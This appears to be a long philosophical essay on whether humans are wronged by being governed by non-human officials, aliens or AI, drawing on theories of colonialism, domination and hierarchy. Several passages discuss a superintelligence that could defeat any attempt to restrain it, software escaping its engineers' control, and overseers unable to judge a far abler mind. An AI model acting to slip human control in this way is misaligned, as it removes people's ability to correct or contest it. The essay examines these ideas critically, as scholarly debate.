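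Williams's managers resemble the second husband. They may be the best government humans have ever had, but Williams never says that anyone chose them.

If people agree to be governed, the agreement has to be fair. Ypi gives the example of the Treaty of Waitangi, which representatives of Queen Victoria and Maori chiefs signed in 1840. In the English text, the chiefs gave up all the rights and powers of sovereignty. In the Maori text, they gave up what the text called government, and the Queen promised to protect the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship, which is close to what we now call sovereignty. Aliens who knew our languages far better than we knew theirs could easily produce a similar treaty.

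The rulers' foreignness matters little in Ypi's account. It distinguishes colonialism from related wrongs such as apartheid, in which Ypi sees the same general wrong between people who share a territory. The wrong can also end while the former colonizer stays. Martinique and Guadeloupe are still French, but their residents are citizens with full political rights and representatives in the French parliament, and Ypi thinks they now suffer no injustice. A commonwealth in which humans and non-humans had equal votes and an equal chance of office would presumably be acceptable for the same reason, even if its voters kept electing non-human ministers. The country with non-human officials lacks this equality because no resident can hold office there, but a human government staffed entirely from abroad lacks it for the same reason.

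Ypi gives the resisters less support than they might expect. Like Kant, she holds that peoples who come into contact have a duty to set up fair terms of association. Visitors must not force residents to accept their terms, but residents may be wrong to refuse fair ones. Humans could therefore be at fault if they simply told well-behaved aliens to go away. But they might not owe the aliens much. Ypi leaves open how close the association has to be, so the non-aggression pact that Williams mentions might be enough.

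Her account has trouble identifying who is wronged. The philosopher Laura Valentini has argued that it is ambiguous, an objection that *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018) examines. Colonizers might be denying equal terms to each colonized person, or to the colonized people as a single collective agent. Choosing between these readings is difficult for a nation and harder for a species. If individuals are wronged, then equal votes and an equal chance of office should put things right, whatever the species of the election's winner. If a collective agent is wronged, such an agent must exist. A tribe may have a council or a chief who can accept or reject a treaty, but nobody could answer for humanity if aliens asked for its consent. The United Nations could answer for its member governments, but many of those governments never asked their own people for consent.

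### Makers and takers

Equal votes may not be enough even for nations. Anna Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, imagines that in 2011, instead of helping the Libyan rebels, France had overthrown Qaddafi and annexed Libya, then governed it justly and given every Libyan the same democratic rights as other French citizens. Stilz thinks the Libyans would still have a claim to a country of their own. Holding a referendum across France and Libya first wouldn't help, because the French majority could carry it alone. She also points out that Ireland elected members to the British parliament from 1801 until independence, and that France gave all adult Algerians the vote in the 1950s, yet most people came to see both independence movements as just.

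Stilz explains these cases by distinguishing two interests people have in their institutions. As "takers", they want institutions that protect them, which a good colonial government can provide. As "makers", they want the institutions to be their own work. She illustrates this second interest with hiring in her university department. If the dean overruled the department's choice, she would feel disrespected, even if the dean appointed the candidate she had voted for.

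Stilz holds that a state is legitimate only if it protects basic rights and most of its citizens freely affirm their part in it. She sees a state as something citizens do together, by paying taxes, obeying the law and cooperating with judges and the police. People who value this joint work care which state they live in. Albert Einstein reportedly did not, and said he regarded allegiance to a government as a business matter, like his relationship with a life insurance company. He would have had no reason to mind if an equally just foreign power had annexed his country, but Stilz believes that most citizens would mind very much.

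Of the theories of foreign rule, this one probably offers the most to residents of the country with non-human officials. They may be unable to see a government with no humans in it as their own work. If most of them feel this way for long enough, on Stilz's view they have a pro tanto claim to different institutions, however good the present ones are.

The claim comes from their alienation, however, and the rulers' foreignness matters only if it causes alienation. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. A nationalist movement pressed for the monarchy's return. But the planters eventually lost their power, discrimination against Hawaiians eased, and 93 per cent of voters in Hawaii supported becoming an American state. Stilz concludes that any reason to restore independence has lapsed. If people came to affirm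 a non-human government in the same way, the reason to replace it would lapse too.

The officials' species would not obviously prevent citizens from regarding the state as their own. If a state is mainly something its citizens do, they can hire others to help them do it. Suppose that humans wrote the constitution, chose non-humans to run the ministries and could dismiss them. They might regard the result as theirs, much as English football supporters went on regarding the national team as theirs under an Italian manager. They would find this far harder if the officials had arrived uninvited with a constitution of their own, but they would also find it hard if those officials were human.

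Stilz separates two ways in which people can fail to affirm a decent state. In the first, the failure comes from a history of oppression. She compares people in this position to the wife of a former alcoholic, who may reasonably want to leave him although he is now sober, loving and sorry. In the second, people are alienated even though relations have been fairly good, as she thinks many are in Scotland and Quebec. She would let these groups redraw political boundaries too, if the burden is moderate, but she thinks their claim is weaker. Residents whose non-human officials took office peacefully and have always behaved well would have only this weaker claim. Their claim might be weaker even than that of the Scots, who can at least complain that the rest of Britain keeps outvoting them on things they care about. Someone who agrees with her government's priorities, and objects only to its members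 being non-human, has weaker grounds for complaint.

Some alienation should probably count for nothing. *Unwanted Compatriots* (2021), a discussion of Stilz's later book *Territorial Sovereignty*, argues that she is inconsistent about how much it matters when people don't want to share a political life with a particular group. She gives this feeling great weight when a region wants to secede. But white citizens may feel just as alienated when black citizens begin to hold office, and few of us think this gives them even a weak claim to a separate state. Before we give any weight to the residents' alienation from non-human officials, we have to know whether it is the kind that should count for nothing. Stilz's theory doesn't help us answer that question, which returns us to the dispute about prejudice.

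David Miller, who is more sympathetic to nationalism, criticizes Stilz from the other direction. Stilz denies that a people exists before its members begin to cooperate politically. Miller argues that theories like hers cannot explain self-determination without tacitly relying on the political identities they reject. In the Libyan case, for example, one might ask why Libyans should vote separately from the French unless they were already a people. If Miller is right, political identity comes before political cooperation, which helps anyone who wants to base a complaint on identity. But the identities in question are political ones, such as being Libyan, and being human has not so far been a political identity.

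### Can good outsiders win people over?

In *Legitimating Alien Rule* (2015), a talk about human foreign rulers, the sociologist Michael Hechter argues that people come to accept rule by outsiders as legitimate to the extent that it is effective and fair. Effective rulers provide a growing economy and ample collective goods that suit the people's culture, and fair rulers follow standards of procedural justice. Hechter thinks these conditions help explain how outsiders have gained legitimacy in organizations of very different sizes.

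The non-human officials would meet both conditions, so on Hechter's theory most residents should come to accept them. Among the cases Stilz describes, Hawaii fits the theory well, but the Irish and the Algerians remained alienated after their government had improved. Hechter could say that the improvements came too late or did not go far enough, and he may well be right. But no evidence could count against the theory if every failure to win acceptance were taken to show that the rulers were not fair enough.

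Aliens would also find it harder than foreigners to meet the requirement that collective goods suit the local culture. A British district officer in Kenya had his own experience of family life and funerals, while an alien might have to learn why people want cemeteries. We have stipulated that the officials are as able as human ones, so they must have learned this. Outside the thought experiment, this worry about competence is one of the more practical reasons for wanting human officials.

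Acceptance doesn't prove that nobody has been wronged, because people can get used to being wronged. It is also less than Stilz is looking for, since Einstein accepted his government as one accepts an insurer. But Hechter's claim, if true, weakens one version of the species-identity complaint. If people who have lived for a generation under good outsiders usually stop minding, they probably objected at first because they expected bad treatment, which was sensible given the history, rather than because their rulers were outsiders.

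### What a people has done

Donahue argues that a people would lose something under an AI *epistocracy* even if they completely accepted it. Epistocracy is rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions. Critics of rule by human experts often say that the experts will favour their own class, or that we will never agree on who they are. Donahue thinks that the most popular objections fail against an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any human being or group of human beings. But he thinks one objection survives, which is that a people, as opposed to the individuals in it, would not have an adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement.

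The British campaign against the slave trade may illustrate what he means. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, many families gave up sugar, and in 1807 Parliament abolished the trade. If an AI had abolished it because that was the correct decision, individuals could still have been brave or generous in their own lives, but the British as a people could not have been proud of ending the trade.

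The example also shows how this opportunity can harm others. The British had run the slave trade for well over a century before they abolished it, and a competent AI would presumably have stopped it much sooner. A people needs the freedom to do wrong together if it is to have the chance to do right together, and other people usually suffer when it does wrong. It would be hard to explain to a captive on a slave ship in 1790 that he must wait while the British improved their record. So even if Donahue has identified a real loss, it should not count for much in some decisions.

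Human guardians would fail in the same way. Donahue directs his objection at every form of epistocracy, including rule by a wise human elite such as the philosopher-kings in Plato's *Republic*. A defender of the species-identity complaint might say that human guardians fail less badly, because at least some of us would be governing. People do take pride in what a few of their compatriots have done, as Americans do in the moon landings. But if supporting an achievement as a spectator is enough for a share in it, then residents who had lived alongside non-human officials for a few generations could share in what those officials achieved. Otherwise, people who obey human guardians have achieved no more than people who obey an AI.

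In either case, the people would still have something to do. A law for housing refugees in private homes works only if households take them in, and a country that did this willingly would deserve some credit, whoever had drafted the law. How much is left to the people depends partly on how much the rulers decide. In *Automatic Authorities*, Seth Lazar (2024) measures power partly by its scope, meaning how much of someone's life it affects. A non-human government that confined itself to courts and taxes would leave a people more to achieve than human guardians who ran everything.

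Lazar also offers a way to tell whether an AI is ruling at all. If a system only applies rules that people have written for it, it may be just a tool, in which case those subject to it are really subject to the people who wrote the rules. An AI very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect people, could act otherwise and is not under another agent's effective control. Lazar thinks that chatbots already have this kind of power over their users, though governing someone involves much more than having power over them.

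Collective self-determination depends on who sets the shared terms of a group's life. Suppose a company's engineers write the rules by which software allocates housing and school places, and the public has no say. Now suppose the engineers lose control of the software, and it sets the rules itself. The engineers have lost power, but the public has no less say than before. If self-determination is what matters, people lose it when they stop deciding, and it makes no further difference to them whether a human or a non-human decides instead.

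Others worry less about what people would achieve under an AI than about whether they could refuse it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate rulers need conditional authorization from a community of relative equals. If people thought a ruler was superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgment. Their authorization would become unconditional, and they would lose their sense of being sources of valid claims, which is part of the basis of their self-respect. The paper accepts using AI to help a public discover what it thinks, as long as the results are not binding. This is a serious objection to some proposals for AI rule. It doesn't apply to officials who are no cleverer than the residents and regularly lose to them before a tribunal, and it would apply to human officials who seemed infallible.

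### A people that has never governed itself

The Libyans in Stilz's example had a country before France annexed it, but humanity as a whole has never had one. It has no parliament and has never held a vote, so aliens governing the Earth could not take away its self-government. They could only take self-government from the particular peoples who had it, and each of those peoples would have the same complaint against them as against a human conqueror.

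Many people, perhaps most, already live under rulers with whom they don't identify. Some belong to a minority whose language the government doesn't use, and others live under a dictator nobody chose. It does not seem to console them that their rulers are human. In the Congo Free State, the private property of King Leopold of Belgium until 1908, officials held men's families hostage until the men brought in their quota of wild rubber. Stilz reports that up to half of the inhabitants died. The Congolese had a human ruler throughout, so if people are owed human rulers because they are human, Leopold's rule met that obligation, and it is very hard to see what value this had.

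The case is extreme, and a defender can say that rule by humans may be a real good and yet worthless under such conditions, as a free press is to someone who is starving. But the subjects of well-run colonies don't seem to have counted the governor's being human in the empire's favour either. Perhaps nobody mentioned it because no one had known any other kind of governor. People sometimes discover that they value a thing only when they are about to lose it, and we have no historical test of whether human rule is one of those things.

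A better reply is that a group can be wronged as a group without ever having governed itself as one. Africans in 1900 were not a single self-governing people, just as humanity is not one now. Yet a nationalist in the Gold Coast who had never been to Kenya and spoke none of its languages could see British rule there as an offence against Africans, himself included. Humans under non-human rule might come to feel the same solidarity, even across borders they had fought over for centuries. In this respect, though, Africans were united largely by how Europeans regarded them. Colonial governments thought someone unfit to rule simply because he was African. If non-human rulers thought the same of humans, people in every country would share a grievance at being ranked beneath their rulers, and no amount of good government could remove it.

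## Domination and inferiority: explanations that do not mention species

The philosophers Philip Pettit and Niko Kolodny have each built a general theory from people's complaints about being ranked beneath others. Pettit thinks the underlying problem is being at someone else's mercy, and Kolodny thinks it is standing below someone. Both had human masters in mind. If either theory accounts for everything that residents could reasonably hold against non-human officials, nobody needs species identity to explain the complaint.

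### The kind master

Pettit belongs to a school of thought called republican, after ancient Rome rather than any modern party. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him marry, trade and go where he likes, and has never hit him. Republicans think the slave is still much less free than his master, because he does all these things by permission, which the master could withdraw tomorrow. They therefore reject the idea that freedom only means that nobody is obstructing you, since that would make the two men about equally free.

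*Friendly AI will still be our master* quotes Pettit's 1997 definition of domination, which has three conditions. One agent dominates another if it is able to interfere with the other, if it can do so arbitrarily, and if this power covers at least some of the choices open to the other. The more fully an agent meets these conditions, the more it dominates.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains these conditions. To interfere is to remove an option, penalise it, deceive someone about it, or credibly threaten any of these. An employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions has the capacity to interfere even if he lets her say what she likes at election time. "Arbitrary" means unchecked, not unfair, so a master has arbitrary power even if he always uses it wisely. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and running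 one's own affairs, so someone whose only power is to decide who gets the window seat does not dominate anyone in a way worth complaining about.

Every government interferes in people's lives, so Pettit has to explain how any government could avoid dominating them. In 1997 his answer was contestation, meaning that a decision isn't arbitrary if people can effectively challenge it when it fails to answer to their interests or ideas. He now says that control over a government requires that citizens be free to leave, that the law make officials treat like cases alike, and that citizens share control over who governs them and how. To judge whether they have enough control, he imagines that the government decides to build a prison behind your house. You will be unhappy, but under a good system you would have reason to call it tough luck, because the system would have produced the same decision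 even if nobody in office had anything against you.

Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test for relations between citizens. People are secure enough if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The test depends on whether they have such reasons, not on how they feel. A shy man can pass it even if he stares at the floor in front of people who couldn't hurt him, and a slave fails it even if he is brave enough to stare his master down.

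None of this mentions species. Pettit thinks companies and states can dominate people, so an alien or an AI with a will of its own presumably can too. Human rulers face the same tests. Whether the governments of the two countries dominate their residents depends on who keeps the tribunals sitting, which the description left open. If the residents can vote their officials out, and the tribunals would go on ruling against the officials even if the officials objected, both governments pass Pettit's tests. If the tribunals sit only because the officials are decent enough to allow it, the residents of both countries are dominated, as the kind master's slave is.

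Pettit's theory explains very well what is wrong with Williams's managers. People have no say in which of their peculiarities the managers remove and no way to stop the treatment, and the managers' benevolence does not answer that objection. The theory also explains how people can have a complaint against rulers who do them no harm, because rulers can wrong them merely by holding power over them. But a human elite using the same methods would wrong them in the same way.

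Residents may not be able to tell from Pettit's theory whom to blame. Pettit says that domination always gives grounds for complaint, but that sometimes the only one to complain to is a bystander who could put things right. A non-human magistrate who took a badly designed post in good faith may have nothing to feel guilty about. The residents could still demand that whoever can redesign the post do so.

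### Pets

Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to a ruler that no tribunal could restrain. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Minsky said that once computers had control, we would survive at their sufferance, and if we were lucky they might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence have concluded that we must make it friendly. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. A dog may be free to roam the house, but only while its owner allows it, and it works hard to please.

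Sparrow thinks free people need a government that listens to them and has to stop when it fails to convince them, ultimately because they could overthrow it. A friendly AI might ask what we wanted, listen to our deliberations and carry out the result, much as a civil service does, and Sparrow grants that this idea has some merit. But writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to restrain it. If so, we could not make it stop, and it would consult us only because it chose to.

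A defender of friendly AI can go further and suppose that the machine will never want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas to their limits. He answers that a guarantee about what the machine will want doesn't reduce its power, because it could still "eat" us if it wanted to. To avoid dominating us, it would have to be unable to act against us, presumably because its design made the desire impossible. Sparrow isn't sure that something so limited would be an agent, or genuinely intelligent, and he doubts that we could impose such limits on a superintelligence. If we did, we would also have permanently fixed the machine's idea of our interests, which might differ from ours.

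Sparrow is probably right that having no intention of harming someone doesn't remove your power over them. Most parents could not bring themselves to starve their baby, but the baby is still in their power. Yet nobody thinks the baby has a complaint about this. A republican can correctly reply that babies have few choices for anyone to interfere with, but the example still suggests that being in someone's power does not always give you grounds for complaint.

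Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, makes a similar point using God as the example. Luck first questions Sparrow's doubt about agency. A person who is incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun is still an agent. Richard Swinburne describes God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and argues that such a being must also be perfectly good. This God could not want to do anything immoral, but people don't usually conclude that God is not an agent. Nobody could overthrow this God, or look God in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow's argument is sound, we should hope that God does not exist. Some atheists do hope so, but anyone who would be glad to learn that God exists has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

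Luck doesn't draw a conclusion about species, but the example suggests that being ruled by a non-human isn't offensive in itself. A great many people have longed to live under God's rule and haven't been offended that God isn't human. A defender of the species-identity complaint might reply that Christians believe God became a man, and that this matters a great deal to them. But Jews and Muslims don't believe this, and they don't seem to mind being ruled by a God who never became human.

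Sparrow's argument depends only on a difference in power, although the word "pet" makes it sound like an objection to the AI's species, or at least to ours, since the animals people keep as pets belong to other species. He says many women and many employees already know what it is like to have to anticipate the wishes of someone who could make trouble for them on a whim. His argument therefore doesn't apply to non-human officials who are no cleverer than the residents, as long as the residents can remove them.

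### Standing below someone

Kolodny set out his rival theory in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He removes the usual grounds for a complaint and looks at what is left, as the comparison between the two countries does. According to Wilson's (2024) review, also titled *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny starts with two familiar kinds of claim. We can ask others to make our lives better, and we can ask them to leave our bodies and perhaps our property alone. Even if a state satisfied both kinds of claim perfectly, most of us would still think it had to justify its power over us. Kolodny infers that we also have a claim not to stand below another person in a social hierarchy. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, quotes him as saying that "when the robes and badges are stripped away" the state is other people.

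On Kolodny's account, a hierarchy consists of inequalities in power, authority or regard. A slave is under his master's power. A member of a low caste may have no particular master, but has much less power than people in higher castes. Authority is power that has become habitual, so that one person routinely gives orders and another obeys. Regard covers the respect, courtesy and willingness to help people receive from others.

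*Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025), a reply to critics, describes a case in which only regard is unequal. The law sets a harsher and more condemnatory punishment for assaulting white people than for assaulting black people, but the two punishments deter equally well. Black people are as safe as white people, but they still have an objection to the law.

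Many inequalities are harmless, and Kolodny lists the factors that "temper" them. An inequality matters less if it is brief, covers only a few subjects, is easy to escape, or holds between people who are equals in some other relationship. For example, a sergeant and the private he commands during the week may play as equals on the same cricket team on Sunday.

People can't easily escape the state, and its decisions affect most of their lives, so it needs further tempering. Officials should have no more discretion than the purpose of their office requires, and everyone under their power should have an equal opportunity to influence how they use it. Kolodny also wants the people as a whole to control the highest officials. Wilson explains that this means the people choose these officials, can overrule them, and give them directions that they follow. If the people control the officials, and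 I have as much influence over the people's decision as you do, then on Kolodny's view I am not below you or the officials.

Sharp points out that a slave who chose his next master in a vote with a million other slaves would still be a slave. He thinks Kolodny can answer this, because equal influence is meant to work together with the other factors. Sharp also thinks Kolodny gives too little weight to exit, since how easily people can escape their rulers depends partly on border policy. Under non-human rule, residents who could move to a neighboring human-run country would have less to complain about than people on a planet where non-humans governed everywhere, but a human world government would be just as hard to leave.

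Non-human officials can satisfy all these conditions. For example, a non-human planning officer satisfies them as well as a human one does if its discretion is narrow and an elected council can overrule it.

According to Sharp, Kolodny doesn't explain why we have claims against inferiority. Claims to a better life rest on our interest in living well, but Kolodny seems to treat claims against inferiority as basic. A defender of species identity could ask why she can't treat a claim to human rulers as basic too. Kolodny's best answer would be that claims against inferiority also explain many other convictions, including our objections to discrimination and corruption, while a claim to human rulers would explain little besides our unease about a situation no one has yet been in.

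### Aliens in orbit

Kolodny thinks republicans end up finding domination everywhere, so that no set of institutions could ever make anybody free. On his reading of their view, an agent dominates you if it could interfere with you, and any group of people who might act together can count as an agent. Your neighbours, for example, could join together and burn your house down. The police could stop them, but then the police could burn it down, and so could anyone strong enough to restrain the police.

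In reply, Pettit distinguishes an existing agent that has power over you from the mere possibility that such an agent will form. Neighbours who have never thought of acting together are not an agent, so they don't dominate you, although you may have reason to be nervous. Similarly, he says that citizens who keep a government in check are a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting and going to court, but no plan for persecuting anyone. Motorists work together to avoid collisions, but that doesn't enable them to organise an attack on cyclists. Pettit seems right about the neighbours, but his reply is less reassuring about citizens, who have sometimes used one of their ready-made plans, voting, to elect a party that promised to persecute a minority.

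Suppose that aliens as powerful as Williams's arrived in orbit, well organised and aware of what they could do to us. On Pettit's theory, they would dominate humanity before they took any office, and they would still dominate it if they later handed every office back to humans and returned to their ships. Domination therefore gives us a reason to object to having overwhelmingly powerful neighbours, but not specifically to being governed by them. Kolodny's theory is more closely tied to government. As Pettit reports, Kolodny thinks people can be inferior only to those with whom they have genuine relationships, and we would have no relationship with aliens who merely watched us from orbit.

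Kolodny's second criticism is that the republican concern with domination is an "unstable amalgam" of two different concerns, one about invasion and one about hierarchy. A mugger, for example, briefly has his victim in his power without ranking above him in society, while a duke ranks above a farmhand even if the duke has no way of interfering with him.

Pettit answers that Kolodny excuses kind superiors too easily. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Suppose he had only goodwill towards her and regretted having this power. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, that would solve Nora's problem, because a superior who neither uses his power nor welcomes it subordinates nobody. Pettit thinks Nora would remain unfree until the law changed. This matters for the two countries, because their officials are kind by stipulation. These officials have to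 use their power, so Kolodny can't excuse them on the ground that they leave it unused. But if they were modest and took no pride in their rank, they would partly answer Kolodny's complaint without answering Pettit's at all.

### Can a non-human be anyone's superior?

Kolodny's theory holds that only "natural individuals", as opposed to collectives and artificial persons, can stand above or below one another. This restriction raises few difficulties when all the rulers are human. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks it is "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective. On this view, the Ministry of Transport is not above you in the way that a duke is, though the minister might be.

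If non-human rulers aren't natural individuals in Kolodny's sense, they could have enormous power over the residents without being anyone's superiors, and the residents would have no claim against them of the kind he describes. The government also wouldn't make any resident inferior to another, as long as it gave no resident more influence than the others. Replacing human officials with equally good non-human ones would then be an improvement, because it would remove the only people in the government to whom a resident could be inferior.

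Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, reach a conclusion of this kind about machines. They discuss systems that apply the law without human discretion, such as cameras that issue traffic tickets and algorithms that decide who gets bail. They worry about the discretion human officials have. A police officer who may search anyone he reasonably suspects has wide freedom to decide whom to suspect, and the authorities often defer to his judgment. Even if every citizen had an equal say in making the rule, the person he stops is subject to his will. An automated system has no will or moods, so people have no reason to seek its favor.

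Sparks and Jayaram think a machine can't be anyone's social superior either, and they support this with one of Kolodny's own arguments. We live under many laws made by people who are now dead. Kolodny points out that this doesn't make the dead our superiors, because we have no continuing social relations with them. Sparks and Jayaram say we have no such relations with a machine.

One might object that somebody has to design and deploy the system. A bank's lending software may just carry out the bankers' wishes on a large scale. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate people, because they influence what people think and do, and users cannot hold the algorithms or their developers to account. Sparks and Jayaram reply that a rule fixed in advance is still better than a case-by-case decision, because people at least know what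 to expect. They add that a public system could avoid the bank's fault altogether. Elected representatives could introduce it, people could contest its decisions, and it could consider only factors that everyone can accept.

This argument depends on the system having no will, whereas a non-human agent acts for reasons or goals of its own. In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for very advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will". They apply it only to their claim that it makes no sense to blame an automated process, but the rest of their case seems to need it too. A speed camera has no views about the motorists it photographs, but an alien magistrate who hears a motorist's excuse and decides to be lenient has the kind of power over him that Sparks and Jayaram wanted to remove.

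An alien magistrate could also plausibly be someone's superior. Imagine a town where humans step off the pavement to let aliens pass, and call them "sir" while the aliens use first names. Shop staff serve every alien before any human. This is a caste system, and it would be absurd to tell the humans that aliens are the wrong kind of thing to rank above them. Kolodny leaves out the state because it is not an individual with whom we could compare ourselves. That reason doesn't apply to an alien, who is such an individual and can give and receive courtesies like anybody else.

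Kolodny's wording doesn't settle whether he would exclude an AI that is a single mind, because "artificial person" is an old term for states and corporations. If people had to defer to such a mind, and it regarded their deference as its due, it would be strange to deny that they were its inferiors just because it was manufactured. But an AI might also run as ten thousand copies that shared memories and had no separate lives. It would then be more like a government department than an individual official, and Kolodny's restriction might apply.

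If non-human rulers count as natural individuals, the residents have the same complaint against them as they would have against human superiors. The complaint would not depend on species, and the same remedies would address it.

Species might still matter through one of the tempering factors, if being fellow humans counts as another relationship in which people are equals. A human official's power to reject your application would then be easier to accept than a non-human's, because you and the human official would be equals in that respect. But slave-owners were fellow humans of their slaves, and this did nothing to temper slavery. Shared humanity seems to help only when people treat one another as equals off duty, which a non-human official can also do, for example by queuing at the baker's and playing cards with his neighbours on equal terms.

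### Changing places with the judge

Sparks and Jayaram admit that most people would feel deeply uneasy if a machine sent them to prison, even if the sentence were perfectly just. One explanation they consider comes closer to species than anything in Pettit or Kolodny. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that a judgment can express the values of a community of equals only if the judge could have been the one on trial. A human judge can think that someone else just happens to be the one answering to the law today. We can't imagine a machine on trial, and it may be hard to imagine an alien on trial, at least for crimes that arise from human appetites. But a human official recruited from abroad could have been born in the country he helps to govern, so this explanation, unlike most of the others, separates non-human officials from human outsiders.

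Sparks and Jayaram doubt that the mere possibility of rulers and ruled changing places matters much. They imagine a society that chooses its rulers at random when they are young and lets them rule for life, with wide discretion in interpreting the law. Anyone might have been chosen, but we would struggle to see the rulers' decisions as democratic. They also note that real judges often rule on people much less fortunate than themselves, in circumstances the judges are unlikely to face. And an alien magistrate who lives under the same laws as everybody else can break most of them, and may have to answer for it if, for example, he speeds on his way to work.

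They think a better explanation is that we can blame a human judge and resent what he did to us, and he is likely to feel it. Nobody can do this to a machine. Its designers are somewhat removed from the decision, and they can often say they didn't foresee it. In this respect the machine is like a clerk who only follows rules he has no power to bend.

If the unease comes from officials' inability to feel guilt or shame, it gives residents no reason to object to non-human officials who can feel them. An official who understood every accusation but was indifferent to all of them would be as frustrating as a machine, whether or not the official was human.

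### Minds too far apart

People can challenge, instruct or blame their rulers only if they have some grasp of what the rulers are doing. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls the assumed match between rulers' minds and ours "cognitive comparability" and argues that the assumption has gone unexamined because it has always held. Rost thinks better institutions can't repair two failures, which concern public justification and domination.

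Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow if they did see it. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit further crimes. Its maker kept its workings a trade secret, and the court let judges use it in sentencing only with warnings about its limitations. The secrecy was a problem, but the program was a simple statistical model that somebody could have explained. A patient reader could also follow a two-hundred-page judgment. But a superintelligence might govern well because it reasoned in ways no human could follow, and then publishing its reasoning in full wouldn't help. On Williams's account, a government owes its subjects a justification that can persuade them, and a superintelligence might be unable to give one even if it were willing.

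Rost also argues that the usual checks on power would fail together. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators, and the government can decline to reappoint its governor. If one check is weak, another may make up for it. But all these checks depend on somebody being able to tell whether the bank is doing its job, and overseers lose this ability when the governing mind is far beyond them.

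A superintelligent ruler would be hard to judge by its results. Rost takes that approach seriously, drawing on Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can apply that test reasonably well to central banks and public health authorities. But a superintelligence would change so much that we could hardly tell how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the measures we used to assess it.

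When a human institution dominates people, republicans recommend reforming it, for instance by narrowing its powers or replacing its officials. Rost thinks domination that comes from the gap in ability between rulers and ruled leaves nothing to reform in this way. Sparrow concludes from much the same premises that people would be unfree. Rost is more cautious, arguing that Pettit did not design his theory to explain what it would mean to contest the decisions of a vastly superior mind, and that we need new theory to answer that question.

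A critic might say that Rost guaranteed the result by taking standards from democratic theory and applying them to a ruler defined as too clever to meet them. Rost replies that the standards don't condemn everything, since they produce mixed verdicts on existing institutions. Central banks largely pass the test of accountability, while emergency powers strain the requirement that people be able to correct those who govern them. But the verdict on superintelligence still follows almost directly from Rost's definition of it, which is about ability. A cabinet of human geniuses would also fail if the gap in ability were wide enough, and an alien of ordinary intelligence would not fail merely for being an alien.

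Rost doesn't always put the point in terms of ability, though. Rost defines comparability as a rough parity of "cognitive architecture" and says that citizens can in principle follow a judge's reasoning because they share the judge's architecture. An alien no cleverer than we are might still think so differently that we couldn't understand its reasons. That is closer to an objection based on species, since human beings in general would have the same trouble. But they would be objecting to their inability to understand the alien, and that objection doesn't arise in the original comparison, where residents can follow the officials' reasons.

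## How far people identify with humanity, and what they dislike in non-human rule

A resident who says she objects to her officials because they are not human may be mistaken about her own reasons. She might really be bothered that nobody can remove them, or that she can't follow how they think. Philosophers have mostly had to guess what people would feel in her position. Psychologists and pollsters have measured some of the relevant attitudes, beginning with whether people identify with humanity at all.

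### Caring about people everywhere

The best-known measure of how far people identify with humanity is the Identification With All Humanity scale, developed by the psychologist Sam McFarland and two colleagues. People answer each of its nine questions about their community, their nation and people all over the world. The questions include how close they feel to each group and how much they care when bad things happen to its members. In *All Humanity Is My Ingroup*, McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012) found that identification with the whole world predicts concern for human rights and humanitarian needs. They also found that this identification is more than empathy, a general belief in treating everyone well, or a lack of ethnocentrism.

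Identifying with humanity can move people to act. *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct* (McFarland, Brown and Webb, 2013) cites studies of people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust. The rescuers most often shared a sense "of belonging to one human family". They risked their lives, it seems, for the reason Williams described, that someone is a human being.

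But the rescuers' identity led them to include people whom others had shut out, and the scale measures the same tendency. It compares how strongly people identify with humanity and with smaller human groups, and none of its questions mentions non-humans. A woman with a perfect score cares about strangers in Peru as well as her neighbours, but we can't tell from her score whether she would mind being governed by non-humans. She might mind less than most people. *Identification with all humanity* (Hamer, Penczek and colleagues, 2021) connects this identification with forgiveness between groups and with attitudes towards immigrants, and someone who welcomes human outsiders may welcome non-human ones too.

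According to *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity*, the scale measures two parts of identification. One is helping, responsibility and loyalty, and the other is simply counting oneself a member of the group. The first strongly influences what the scale predicts about people's other attitudes. A defender of the species-identity complaint could point to loyalty, but a critic could reply that helping and responsibility are about looking after people, which the non-human officials do as well as human ones would.

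It is harder to say how strongly people identify with humanity compared with their nation. *Beyond WEIRD societies* (Hamer, Penczek and colleagues, 2026) cites World Values Survey data from 58 countries, in which most people saw themselves as world citizens in every country except Morocco, Russia and Egypt. But someone can agree that she is a world citizen and still care far more about being Polish. The paper's own study doesn't rank the two attachments, because each participant answered questions about only one group, such as "all humanity" or "people all over the world".

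If residents care much more about their nation than about humanity, a human official recruited from abroad already lacks the membership they value most, so replacing him with an alien might make little difference to them.

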